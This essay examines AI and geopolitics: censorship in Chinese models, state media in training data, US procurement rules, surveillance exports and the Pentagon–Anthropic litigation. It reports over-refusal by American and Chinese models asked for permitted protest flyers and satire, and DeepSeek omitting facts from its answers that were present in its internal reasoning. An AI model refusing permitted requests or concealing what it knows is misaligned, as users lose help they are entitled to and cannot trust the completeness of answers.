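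Building a model locally does seem to affect its values. In Buyl and colleagues' study, Jais and Silma, two models made for Arabic speakers, were at one extreme of the ideological range, and Teuken, a German model meant to reflect European values, was near the other. All three are small, and their users give up a good deal of capability. Developers could lose less capability by post-training a strong open-weight model, American or Chinese, on local material, since Bladon and Bent saw preferences change most during post-training. For this purpose, whether the weights are public matters more than which country they came from.

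Language creates a separate problem for these users. In Barmettler's referendum test, Mistral voted yes on 17 per cent of proposals in German. In Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers in Switzerland, it refused 42 per cent of the questions and voted yes on 82 per cent of those it answered. Martorell and colleagues left two models out of their language comparison because the models' Swahili was unusable. When users asked for help improving their own position at nobody's expense, the remaining models refused more often in Swahili than on average across the eight languages tested.

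Speakers of smaller languages are also badly placed to notice such differences. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten possible pairs of models switched order on the left-right or libertarian-authoritarian scale between English and one of the other languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that regulators and researchers test models almost entirely in English, so developers have the most reason to correct political bias in English, and someone who reads only Spanish can't see what English speakers get. The problem is probably smaller for some languages than for others. Their paper cites a study of five Western European languages that found very few differences, and developers of any nationality have plenty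 of text in those languages.

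## Censorship and state media in what models say

A government can decide what models output by giving orders to the developers under its authority, so a model's national origin matters a great deal for this kind of influence. Origin hardly matters at all for the influence of state media, because a government can publish so much text that developers everywhere collect it from the web and train on it, including companies that have never dealt with that government.

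### How China's rules reach a model

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Any service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had done so, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that specialises in Asia.

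The details are in a national standard in force since November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft. It requires developers to sample each source of data before training, reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter what remains. During training, they must correct the model, for instance with test questions or with examples that human reviewers have approved. Once the service is open, they must screen what users type and suspend those who keep entering banned material.

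The developer also has to keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions. When it samples the model's answers to those questions, at least 90 per cent must be free of 31 listed risks. Many of these risks, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and leaked trade secrets, would worry a regulator anywhere. Even the category for violations of socialist values covers terrorism and pornography as well as subversion.

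Under the rules on refusal, the developer writes one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, which has to include questions about China's system, history, and heroes and martyrs. A developer therefore can't pass by making its model refuse all questions about China. The model's answers also must not harm the national image, which gives the developer a good reason to teach it the official position. Developers have some leeway because the must-answer questions aren't public. CEIAS points out that a model could pass and still refuse many harmless questions that come close to a sensitive subject.

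The regulator can fine a company or shut it down. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the regulator made companies change their models. According to the regulator, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the security company 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive content.

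### What the US government can require

American developers don't need the government's approval for what their models say about politics. The main federal rule on the subject covers only what the government buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed in July, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that the developer hasn't deliberately built in partisan judgments, unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them.

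One of Trump's examples, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, is a fair complaint about accuracy. But the only ideology he names is diversity, equity and inclusion, and ideas he associates with it, such as critical race theory and "transgenderism". This version of neutrality is therefore one-sided, and a later president could use the same purchasing rule against different ideas.

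The order requires little of vendors, who can comply by disclosing the standing instructions they give a model, its specifications or its test results. Agencies should avoid asking for the weights. If a vendor breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem in reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Vought, the White House budget director, followed up with a seven-page memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025) describes the memo as a set of transparency requirements. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to Digital Policy Alert. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on including both principles in all its new orders for language models.

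Companies also face informal pressure. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump encouraging all American companies, whether or not they sell to the government, to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology". A company that sells one model to government agencies and the public has a reason to adjust it for everyone, because separate versions cost money. It is unclear whether any company has done this.

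Beijing can close a company and keep its model off the Chinese market, where developers must register before they can legally offer a chatbot to the public. Under this order, Washington can only decline to buy a model, so an American developer can turn down federal contracts and sell the same model to everyone else. American courts would probably strike down a law that told private companies which political opinions their models may express.

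### What Chinese models refuse to answer

In a study published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models to see whether China's rules show up in them. They drew the questions from events that censors had deleted from social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Four of the models were Chinese (Baichuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (three from OpenAI and two versions of Meta's Llama 2). With few exceptions, they asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

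When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

The results on accuracy are less clear-cut. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key facts of the correct answer. But the figure was 8.3 per cent for both Baichuan and ChatGLM, within the 6 to 10 per cent range for OpenAI's models.

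Some of the inaccurate answers dispute the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him as a democracy activist. Other answers leave out the main point. One about internet censorship never mentions the Great Firewall and talks about managing the internet "in accordance with the law". Others are false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That could be an ordinary error by a model trained on little information about him, although censorship may be the reason there was so little.

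Chinese models might also refuse more because they are weaker, or because their makers built them for different customers. Pan and Xu tested this by looking separately at 30 of the less sensitive questions, such as those about regulations and historical events that people in China may discuss. If weak technology were the cause, the Chinese models should have struggled with these too, but they refused far fewer of them and gave answers about as long as the American models' answers.

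This is good evidence against the explanation that the Chinese models were just worse. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that censors' deletions left gaps in Chinese training data, because Pan and Xu had checked that information on the 30 subjects was available on Baidu, a censored search engine, so Chinese text on them was plentiful too. To address this, they also asked the questions in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the language made much less difference than whether the model was Chinese or American, so gaps in Chinese-language data can't explain most of the difference between the two groups.

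The timing also suggests that regulation causes the refusals. The version of ChatGLM that refused only 10 per cent of the questions was released before the 2023 measures took effect, and the Chinese models released afterwards all refused many more. This is only a hint, because it rests on one early model, and ChatGLM's origins in academic research might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu say they haven't proved that regulation causes the refusals, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits as well.

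### Newer Chinese models

Three of those four Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025, so they can't show how current ones behave. In April 2026, CEIAS tested four newer models, mostly on questions about countries other than China. It asked the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin, on subjects from food to political opposition. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how much China had displaced the country in the question. A score of 2 meant that material about China had largely crowded out the answer, and a 3 meant that the answer barely mentioned the country and read like a Chinese government statement.

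Asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi began with Australia's dedication to world peace, then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and a "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's slogans. Most answers weren't like this. In English, just under 10 per cent of answers (551 of 5,760) scored 2 or 3, and questions about food, geography and education rarely produced those scores. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive subjects, and on all 40 questions about Taiwan, which CEIAS counted separately.

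| Model | Sensitive subjects, in English | Sensitive subjects, in Mandarin | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 83 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35 | 75 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 62 | 50 |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14 | about 14 | 97.5 |

The subject triggered these answers, regardless of whether the country was friendly or hostile to Beijing. China's rules plausibly explain this. A developer can get into serious trouble over a bad answer about Tibet, but not over a useless answer about human rights in Estonia. Training that makes a model recite official phrases whenever human rights come up therefore does the developer little harm, but it leaves users abroad with useless answers.

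The models also differ widely, although all four developers are subject to the same law. Qwen rarely changed the subject to China in either language, but it was the strictest of the four on Taiwan. When asked about Taiwanese cuisine, it first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. The government seems to insist on a few points and leave developers some choice about the rest.

CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and used an American company's model to score the answers. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. CEIAS also tested no American models, so it has no baseline for how often models discuss their maker's country when the question doesn't call for it.

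The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller on questions without an obvious political trigger. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned 1,200 news stories into general questions with no names, places or dates, such as what happens to a society when companies shrink. They gave the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In the simplified characters used in mainland China, 6.8 per cent of DeepSeek's answers and 4.8 per cent of the OpenAI model's answers contained signs of Chinese propaganda. In the traditional characters used in Taiwan, the figures were 2.4 and 1.6 per cent. In English, DeepSeek gave one such answer and OpenAI's model gave two.

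DeepSeek stood out more for hostility to the United States, which appeared in 5 per cent of its answers in simplified Chinese and in none of OpenAI's. An American model again did the scoring, this time one from OpenAI, and even a faint trace of hostility counted. Someone who asks DeepSeek everyday questions in English will probably see very little propaganda.

Some Western and Russian models withhold political information, as some Chinese models do. Lijffijt and De Bie (2025) asked 14 models from the three groups about political figures, using the six official UN languages. They found refusals or significant omissions in every group, mostly tailored to the developer's home country.

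### State media in everyone's training data

No Chinese official can give OpenAI orders, yet its model's answers contain propaganda. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) offers an explanation in six linked studies. They trace state-coordinated media, the paper's term for news text that a government has written or selected for publication, from the web into models.

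Researchers started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for long stretches of the same wording in CulturaX, a public training set made from web pages. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the text from other sites that had copied it.

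American companies keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested indirectly for what it contains. They gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether the models could finish them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases common on the Chinese web in general. The state-coordinated text was very probably in their training data.

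To test how such text affects a model, the team gave separate copies of Meta's small Llama 2 extra pretraining on scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news, or ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. After 64,000 articles, the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy, not an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on web pages both called it an autocracy.

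This is the only one of the six studies that shows cause and effect, but it probably exaggerates the size of the effect. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so the 6,400 articles made up a far larger share of its Chinese training data than they would for a commercial model.

Waight and colleagues studied commercial models by using the fact that a model draws more on Chinese text when asked in Chinese. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers in unlabelled pairs, all in one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that weren't about China. With an AI model as the judge, the figure ranged from 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88 per cent for the larger Claude Opus.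 The pattern held for real people's questions about Xi or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The last study covers 37 countries that are home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their language, such as Denmark and Turkmenistan. If state media causes the effect, it should be strongest where the press is least free. Waight and colleagues did find that the less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government compared with the answers in English.

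This result may have other causes: people who live under a repressive government may praise it online out of fear or conviction, and its critics may write in English from abroad. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies, taken alone, has a more innocent explanation, but argue that state control best explains them together. That seems right, though they haven't shown how large the effect is in commercial models. An answer that is "more favourable than in English" may also just be less critical. The models in the paper are old, but the team reports replicating the commercial tests and the 37-country comparison on the newest models available at publication.

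An American lead wouldn't stop Chinese state media from influencing what models say. Someone in Toronto who asks an American model about Xi in Chinese will probably get a more favourable answer than someone there who asks in English. But a developer's country still affects what it can do about this. OpenAI and Anthropic are free to look for state-coordinated text in their training data and remove it or give it less weight. If a Chinese developer did the same, its model would become more critical of the government, which Chinese law gives it strong reason to avoid.

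### American models that avoid criticising authoritarian rulers

Some American models also decline to criticise authoritarian governments, even when the user lives in a free country. The evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. In March 2026 the board tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek, with requests in English from an address in Australia. It asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or don't enforce them.

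On average, the models refused 34 per cent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about the others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the widest gaps, at 59 per cent against 16. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 per cent against 1, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 30 against 0, and DeepSeek's two models 30 against 4 and 35 against 7. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated both groups about equally, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing. (One table in the board's report gives different figures for some models, apparently because its rows are mislabelled.) The maker's country explains very little of the variation, since two Google models behaved very differently and DeepSeek's fell within the American range.

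As the board warns, the reasons the models gave for refusing don't show why they refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at one point saying that it wouldn't criticise him "or any other political leader". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which doesn't apply in Australia.

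Sympathy for these governments probably doesn't explain the refusals. The board also asked the models whether people should support each government. Llama 4 Maverick, which had refused every request for a flyer against Xi, never recommended supporting any of the restrictive governments, and it usually cited human rights. When models advised against joining a protest in those countries, they often mentioned the danger to the user. Developers train models to avoid helping people come to harm, and a protest flyer can put someone in prison in Thailand but not in Chile. But the refusals still mean that a Thai exile in Melbourne can't get help that a Chilean can.

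Local law doesn't explain the figures for Taiwan. Taiwan has a free press, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests to criticise its authorities, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four free countries. Perhaps the model had learned to treat anything connected with the dispute over Taiwan as sensitive. Osmonbekov (2026), who reported on both studies for Fortune, notes that neither the board's results nor those of Waight and colleagues show that Beijing deliberately manipulated an American company.

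### How much this affects people outside China

The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, but that doesn't mean many Americans get their political information from them. A company can use one for years to write code or sort invoices without asking it about politics. Pan and Xu add that people who ask a Chinese model about Tiananmen are often testing it and already know the answer. Censorship does more harm to someone who asks out of curiosity and doesn't realise the subject is sensitive.

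Censorship can also turn up in unexpected places. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because the rocks nearby carry inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Geologists have worried about bias in GeoGPT, a research assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen. CEIAS cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time. Mentioning a sensitive subject, for example by saying the program was for use in Tibet, made severe security flaws up to 50 per cent more likely.

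None of these studies measured whether the answers changed anyone's mind, but there is evidence that conversations with a model can. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Potter and colleagues in which undecided American voters talked with a chatbot about politics, and their stated support moved by 3.9 percentage points after five exchanges. Waight and colleagues cite several other studies that found models persuasive. But a conversation about two election candidates is very different from one evasive answer about Xinjiang. An outright refusal may not persuade anybody, and users can at least see that they need to look elsewhere. A smooth answer that omits the main fact is more worrying because the user has no reason to check it.

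While the two countries' models are only months apart, people outside China can easily use a Chinese model for tasks like spreadsheets and switch to an American one for questions about Chinese politics. A long Chinese lead would make switching between them less convenient, since the best general assistant would be censored. Who leads makes little difference to people in China, because their government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 and could block a better American model just as easily.

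Users who have a model's weights may be able to remove the censorship themselves. Running the model on their own computers avoids the controls on the developer's website, such as the one that makes Ernie Bot delete a whole conversation after certain questions, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training. CEIAS cites the study R1dacted, which found that DeepSeek-R1 still censored its answers when run locally.

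More post-training should be able to undo much of this, as it can change a model's other preferences. The missing facts are often still in the model. In work described by CEIAS, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's internal reasoning that the model then rewrote or left out of its final answer. In such cases, retraining only has to get the model to state those facts in its answers.

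Omissions and slant from pretraining are harder to fix. New training can supply missing facts about a dissident, but Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular training text without making the model worse. Retraining also takes money and skill, and somebody has to notice the problem first. CEIAS collected its answers from models available to anyone through an ordinary commercial service, and at least some of those models still repeated Beijing's position.

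## Surveillance and political repression

Surveillance helps a government find people who object despite its censorship. People who fear a Chinese lead in AI often merge three separate questions about surveillance: what a government does to its own citizens, what its companies sell abroad, and whether having the world's best model changes either.

### Why repression has needed so many people

Anthropic fears that AI could free rulers from their dependence on human enforcers. How far it could do so depends on which part of the work of repression it takes over, because that work requires informers and analysts as well as police officers and soldiers.

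Repression starts with collecting data, and machines already do most of that. *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial recognition in China (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), describes a 2018 contract in which a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people. The data then has to be analysed. Facial recognition does part of this by matching faces to names, and language models could analyse messages and calls, which used to require a person. Software can also help choose targets by ranking people by how likely they are to organise a protest. In the last stage, enforcement, a computer can block a bank card, but officers still have to make arrests.

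AI can replace informers and analysts well before it can replace soldiers. This weakens the argument somewhat, because rulers most fear soldiers refusing orders. But a government that can identify organisers early may never have to order soldiers to shoot.

Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, the region in western China that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. By its account, state security agencies there have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that humans alone could not have achieved. Anthropic expects frontier models to make such a system cheaper and more pervasive, though the example also shows that a government can carry out large-scale repression without them.

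### What facial recognition has done for Chinese police

Beraja and colleagues studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost three million government purchasing contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

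Unrest led police to buy more surveillance technology. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by about 0.4.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is unrelated to what the police bought the year before. They tested if weather that favours protest led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

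Such weather led to less unrest where the police had more AI. In standardised units, its effect was 0.92 where the police had an average amount of AI and 0.69 where they had one standard deviation more, a reduction of a quarter. Where the police had more AI and more cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

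The basic estimate is not very precise. It is statistically significant at the 10 per cent level, and at the 5 per cent level with some extra controls. News reports are also an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors its press, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors treat differently. The economists don't think that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

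They also found that police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This fits the claim that AI replaces some of the labour of repression, though hiring fewer patrol officers is still far from running a police state without any.

Repression helped the companies too. In the two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, they produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, many of them for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police demand and police data gave Chinese companies an advantage that they could take abroad, which is one way a country's political system can affect its technology.

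### Who buys surveillance AI, and from whom

The same economists then studied that trade in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They used company announcements and news reports to collect 1,636 international deals made between 2008 and 2021. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies. "Mature democracies" are countries that score at least 7 on a standard democracy scale that goes up to 10.

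| Supplier | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Weak democracies and autocracies bought almost three times as often from China as from the United States, but about two-thirds of their deals were with suppliers from other countries. Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems, with 124 deals to China's 158. The German company Bosch sold security equipment to China for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an Israeli company supplied Brazil's federal police. These figures count deals, not their value, but in the few cases where the price is known, the median contract was worth about $22 million for both Chinese and other suppliers.

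Autocracies tend to be poorer and may buy from China for reasons unrelated to politics. Beraja and colleagues therefore allowed for each buyer's income and distance from the seller, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced products such as robots. On that basis, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. For the United States, the difference was about zero. American companies therefore didn't favour autocracies, but they did still supply them, and one issued a press release about its deal with Kuwait.

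The American lean towards mature democracies doesn't seem to come from scruples either. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits on such sales, the earliest in 2018. American exports leaned towards mature democracies at least as much before 2018 as they did later. American companies may have kept quiet about embarrassing deals, but China still stood out in a comparison with the rest of the world that excluded the United States.

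The timing of the deals gives a better idea of what the buyers wanted. A weak democracy or autocracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a deal with a Chinese supplier in a year when its unrest was one standard deviation higher. Purchases of Chinese weapons rose in the same way, but purchases from the United States and purchases of other advanced Chinese technology did not.

Elections also tended to become less fair in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest. The economists don't claim that the systems caused this, since a government that is becoming more repressive may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. The decline in fairness was about as large when such governments bought from the United States during unrest, although that estimate is much less certain. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems had no such decline. The buyer's institutions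 therefore seem to matter more than where the equipment came from.

One of the 21 undemocratic or weakly democratic countries that bought a lot of Chinese AI during unrest became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought little. This gap is less alarming than it seems, because with so few countries, chance alone would produce one at least as large nearly one time in five.

### What a better model would add

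All of these deals date from before ChatGPT, and none required a frontier model. Picking out faces in a crowd takes cameras, a database of photographs and software that many companies sell. The police in Heilongjiang could have signed the same contract in 2018 even if American developers had been two years further ahead.

Frontier models could matter more for reading messages. A facial-recognition system can show that two people met, but a language model might work out from their messages what they were planning, and could do so for millions of people at once. However, China already has models that can summarise a conversation, and Anthropic acknowledges that the country's security services could make up for a lag of some months by adopting models quickly.

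Computing power may limit surveillance more than the quality of the models does. Running a capable model on the messages of a whole population takes many chips, and Chinese companies are short of them. Export controls could therefore restrict how many people the police can monitor closely, even if Chinese models were as good as American ones. This is an argument for the controls whichever country has the best model. However, the police could partly get around the limit by using a small model to pick out the few messages worth a closer look.

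Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, which doesn't make it a threat to others, and that Americans should ask whether a country is aggressive. The essay points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI. Repression inside China doesn't by itself endanger Americans, but the question here is whether the world would be worse off, and the freedom of 1.4 billion people counts for a lot in that. However, an American lead would help these people only if it kept useful surveillance tools out of their government's hands, and it is too late to do that for most of the tools in use.

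A long Chinese lead might still worsen repression in other countries. Chinese companies already sell more surveillance AI to undemocratic governments than American companies do, and they would also have the best product. Governments that now buy cameras could buy a system that also reads and interprets what people write.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An American lead would protect people from surveillance only if something restrains the American government. A dispute in 2026 tested whether a developer's refusal could do that.

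MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. On 27 February, after the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with the company, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on 3 March, under two laws.

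Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Claude, and Fortune (2026) noted reports in March that the armed forces were still using it to process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran.

Anthropic brought two cases, one over each law. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August, finding that the government had misused one of the laws and had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Lin permanently blocked the declaration that relied on it.

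The other law covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could use it against Anthropic without showing that the company had hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence the court found sufficient: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that a refusal in the middle of an operation could cost lives. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

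The two courts also disagreed about the motive, which Lin saw as retaliation and the appeals court saw as a failed contract negotiation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's review of the rulings, calls the appeals court's reasoning inconsistent with Lin's findings. It warns that this reasoning could allow the government to act against other contractors it dislikes.

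The Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts for now, but the dispute isn't over. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials supported the request. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed it on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

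The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses" is reasonable in principle, because nobody elected Anthropic and in a democracy the law should decide what the armed forces may do. But that standard protects people only as well as the law does, and legislators wrote much of the law on surveillance when reading everyone's messages would have taken an impossible number of analysts. The need for so many analysts restrained governments even where the law didn't. A model that can read the messages removes that restraint in the United States as well as in China.

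Claude's refusals resemble those of human enforcers. People who worry about automated repression fear a machine that never refuses an order, yet the appeals court accepted that such refusals make a machine a security risk. Armies need reliable tools, but a democratic government that buys only models that can't refuse will remove the same safeguard it fears China will remove.

### What courts, elections and the press can stop

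The litigation shows a difference between the two countries. An American company refused its government's demand, criticised it in public, sued and won one of its two cases. Chinese developers have no comparable protection. Beraja and colleagues cite the treatment of Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, after he angered the Communist Party as a sign that even China's most successful entrepreneurs are not safe.

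Still, neither ruling limits what the American government may do with AI. The judges decided whether the Pentagon could punish a supplier, but not whether mass surveillance with AI is legal. Lin's ruling also doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and MeriTalk reports that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems. If another supplier accepts the terms Anthropic rejected, the surveillance Anthropic objected to can go ahead with a different model. Refusal is an effective check only if most of the capable developers refuse, or if lawmakers write the same limits into law.

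Courts are also slow and depend on somebody knowing enough to sue. The best-known example is the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A secret court approved it from 2006, and the public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden gave documents to journalists. An appeals court ruled it unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it that year. The press, the courts and elected politicians all acted, but only after the programme had run for years. AI may make such programmes harder to expose, because fewer people need to take part and so fewer can leak. Government lawyers have also argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Judges and reporters would find the models even harder to evaluate.

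Voters can replace a government that abuses surveillance if they learn of the abuse and the government hasn't used the same tools against its opponents. But the next government inherits the databases and legal precedents, and may use them too. The former officials warned of this in their brief, which said the ruling would let "this and future administrations" punish any company that falls out of favour.

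These checks do least for people abroad. Anthropic's exception for mass surveillance covered only Americans, so even if the Pentagon had accepted it in full, the company's terms would still have allowed mass surveillance of foreigners. Someone in Kuwait whose government buys an American surveillance system can't vote in the United States and has little chance of being heard in its courts. American voters could press Congress to ban such sales, but the limits IBM, Microsoft and Google announced were company policies, which their managers can withdraw.

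## Who gets the income from AI

Governments that want to lead in AI usually expect this to make their country richer. The US government's action plan promises economic benefits alongside military ones, and Chinese policy documents call AI "a new engine of economic development", according to Business Standard's *How China using cheap AI will get the world hooked*. Whether either government is right depends on who gets the money. When a company cuts costs with AI, the savings can go to the model's developer, to chipmakers and data-centre owners, to the company's shareholders, to its customers through lower prices, or to the tax authorities. Some of its workers may lose their wages. Most of the beneficiaries can be in any country, so a country gains from hosting the developer mainly to the extent that developers keep a large share of the savings.

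### How little innovators kept in the past

The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology goes to the companies that introduce it. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, an NBER summary of his work, puts the share at about 2.2 per cent for American business outside farming in the decades after the Second World War. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, as competition pushed prices down.

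This result arises because innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of the gain as extra profit, and that profit shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as rivals copy them. If an invention is worth $100 a year to society, its inventor gets $7 in the first year, about $2.30 after five years and 75 cents after ten, while society still gets $100 a year. Adding up all the years requires a discount rate, because money now is worth more than money later. At an illustrative rate of 9 per cent, and if the benefit never shrinks, the innovator's share of the total is 7 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20), or about 2.2 per cent.

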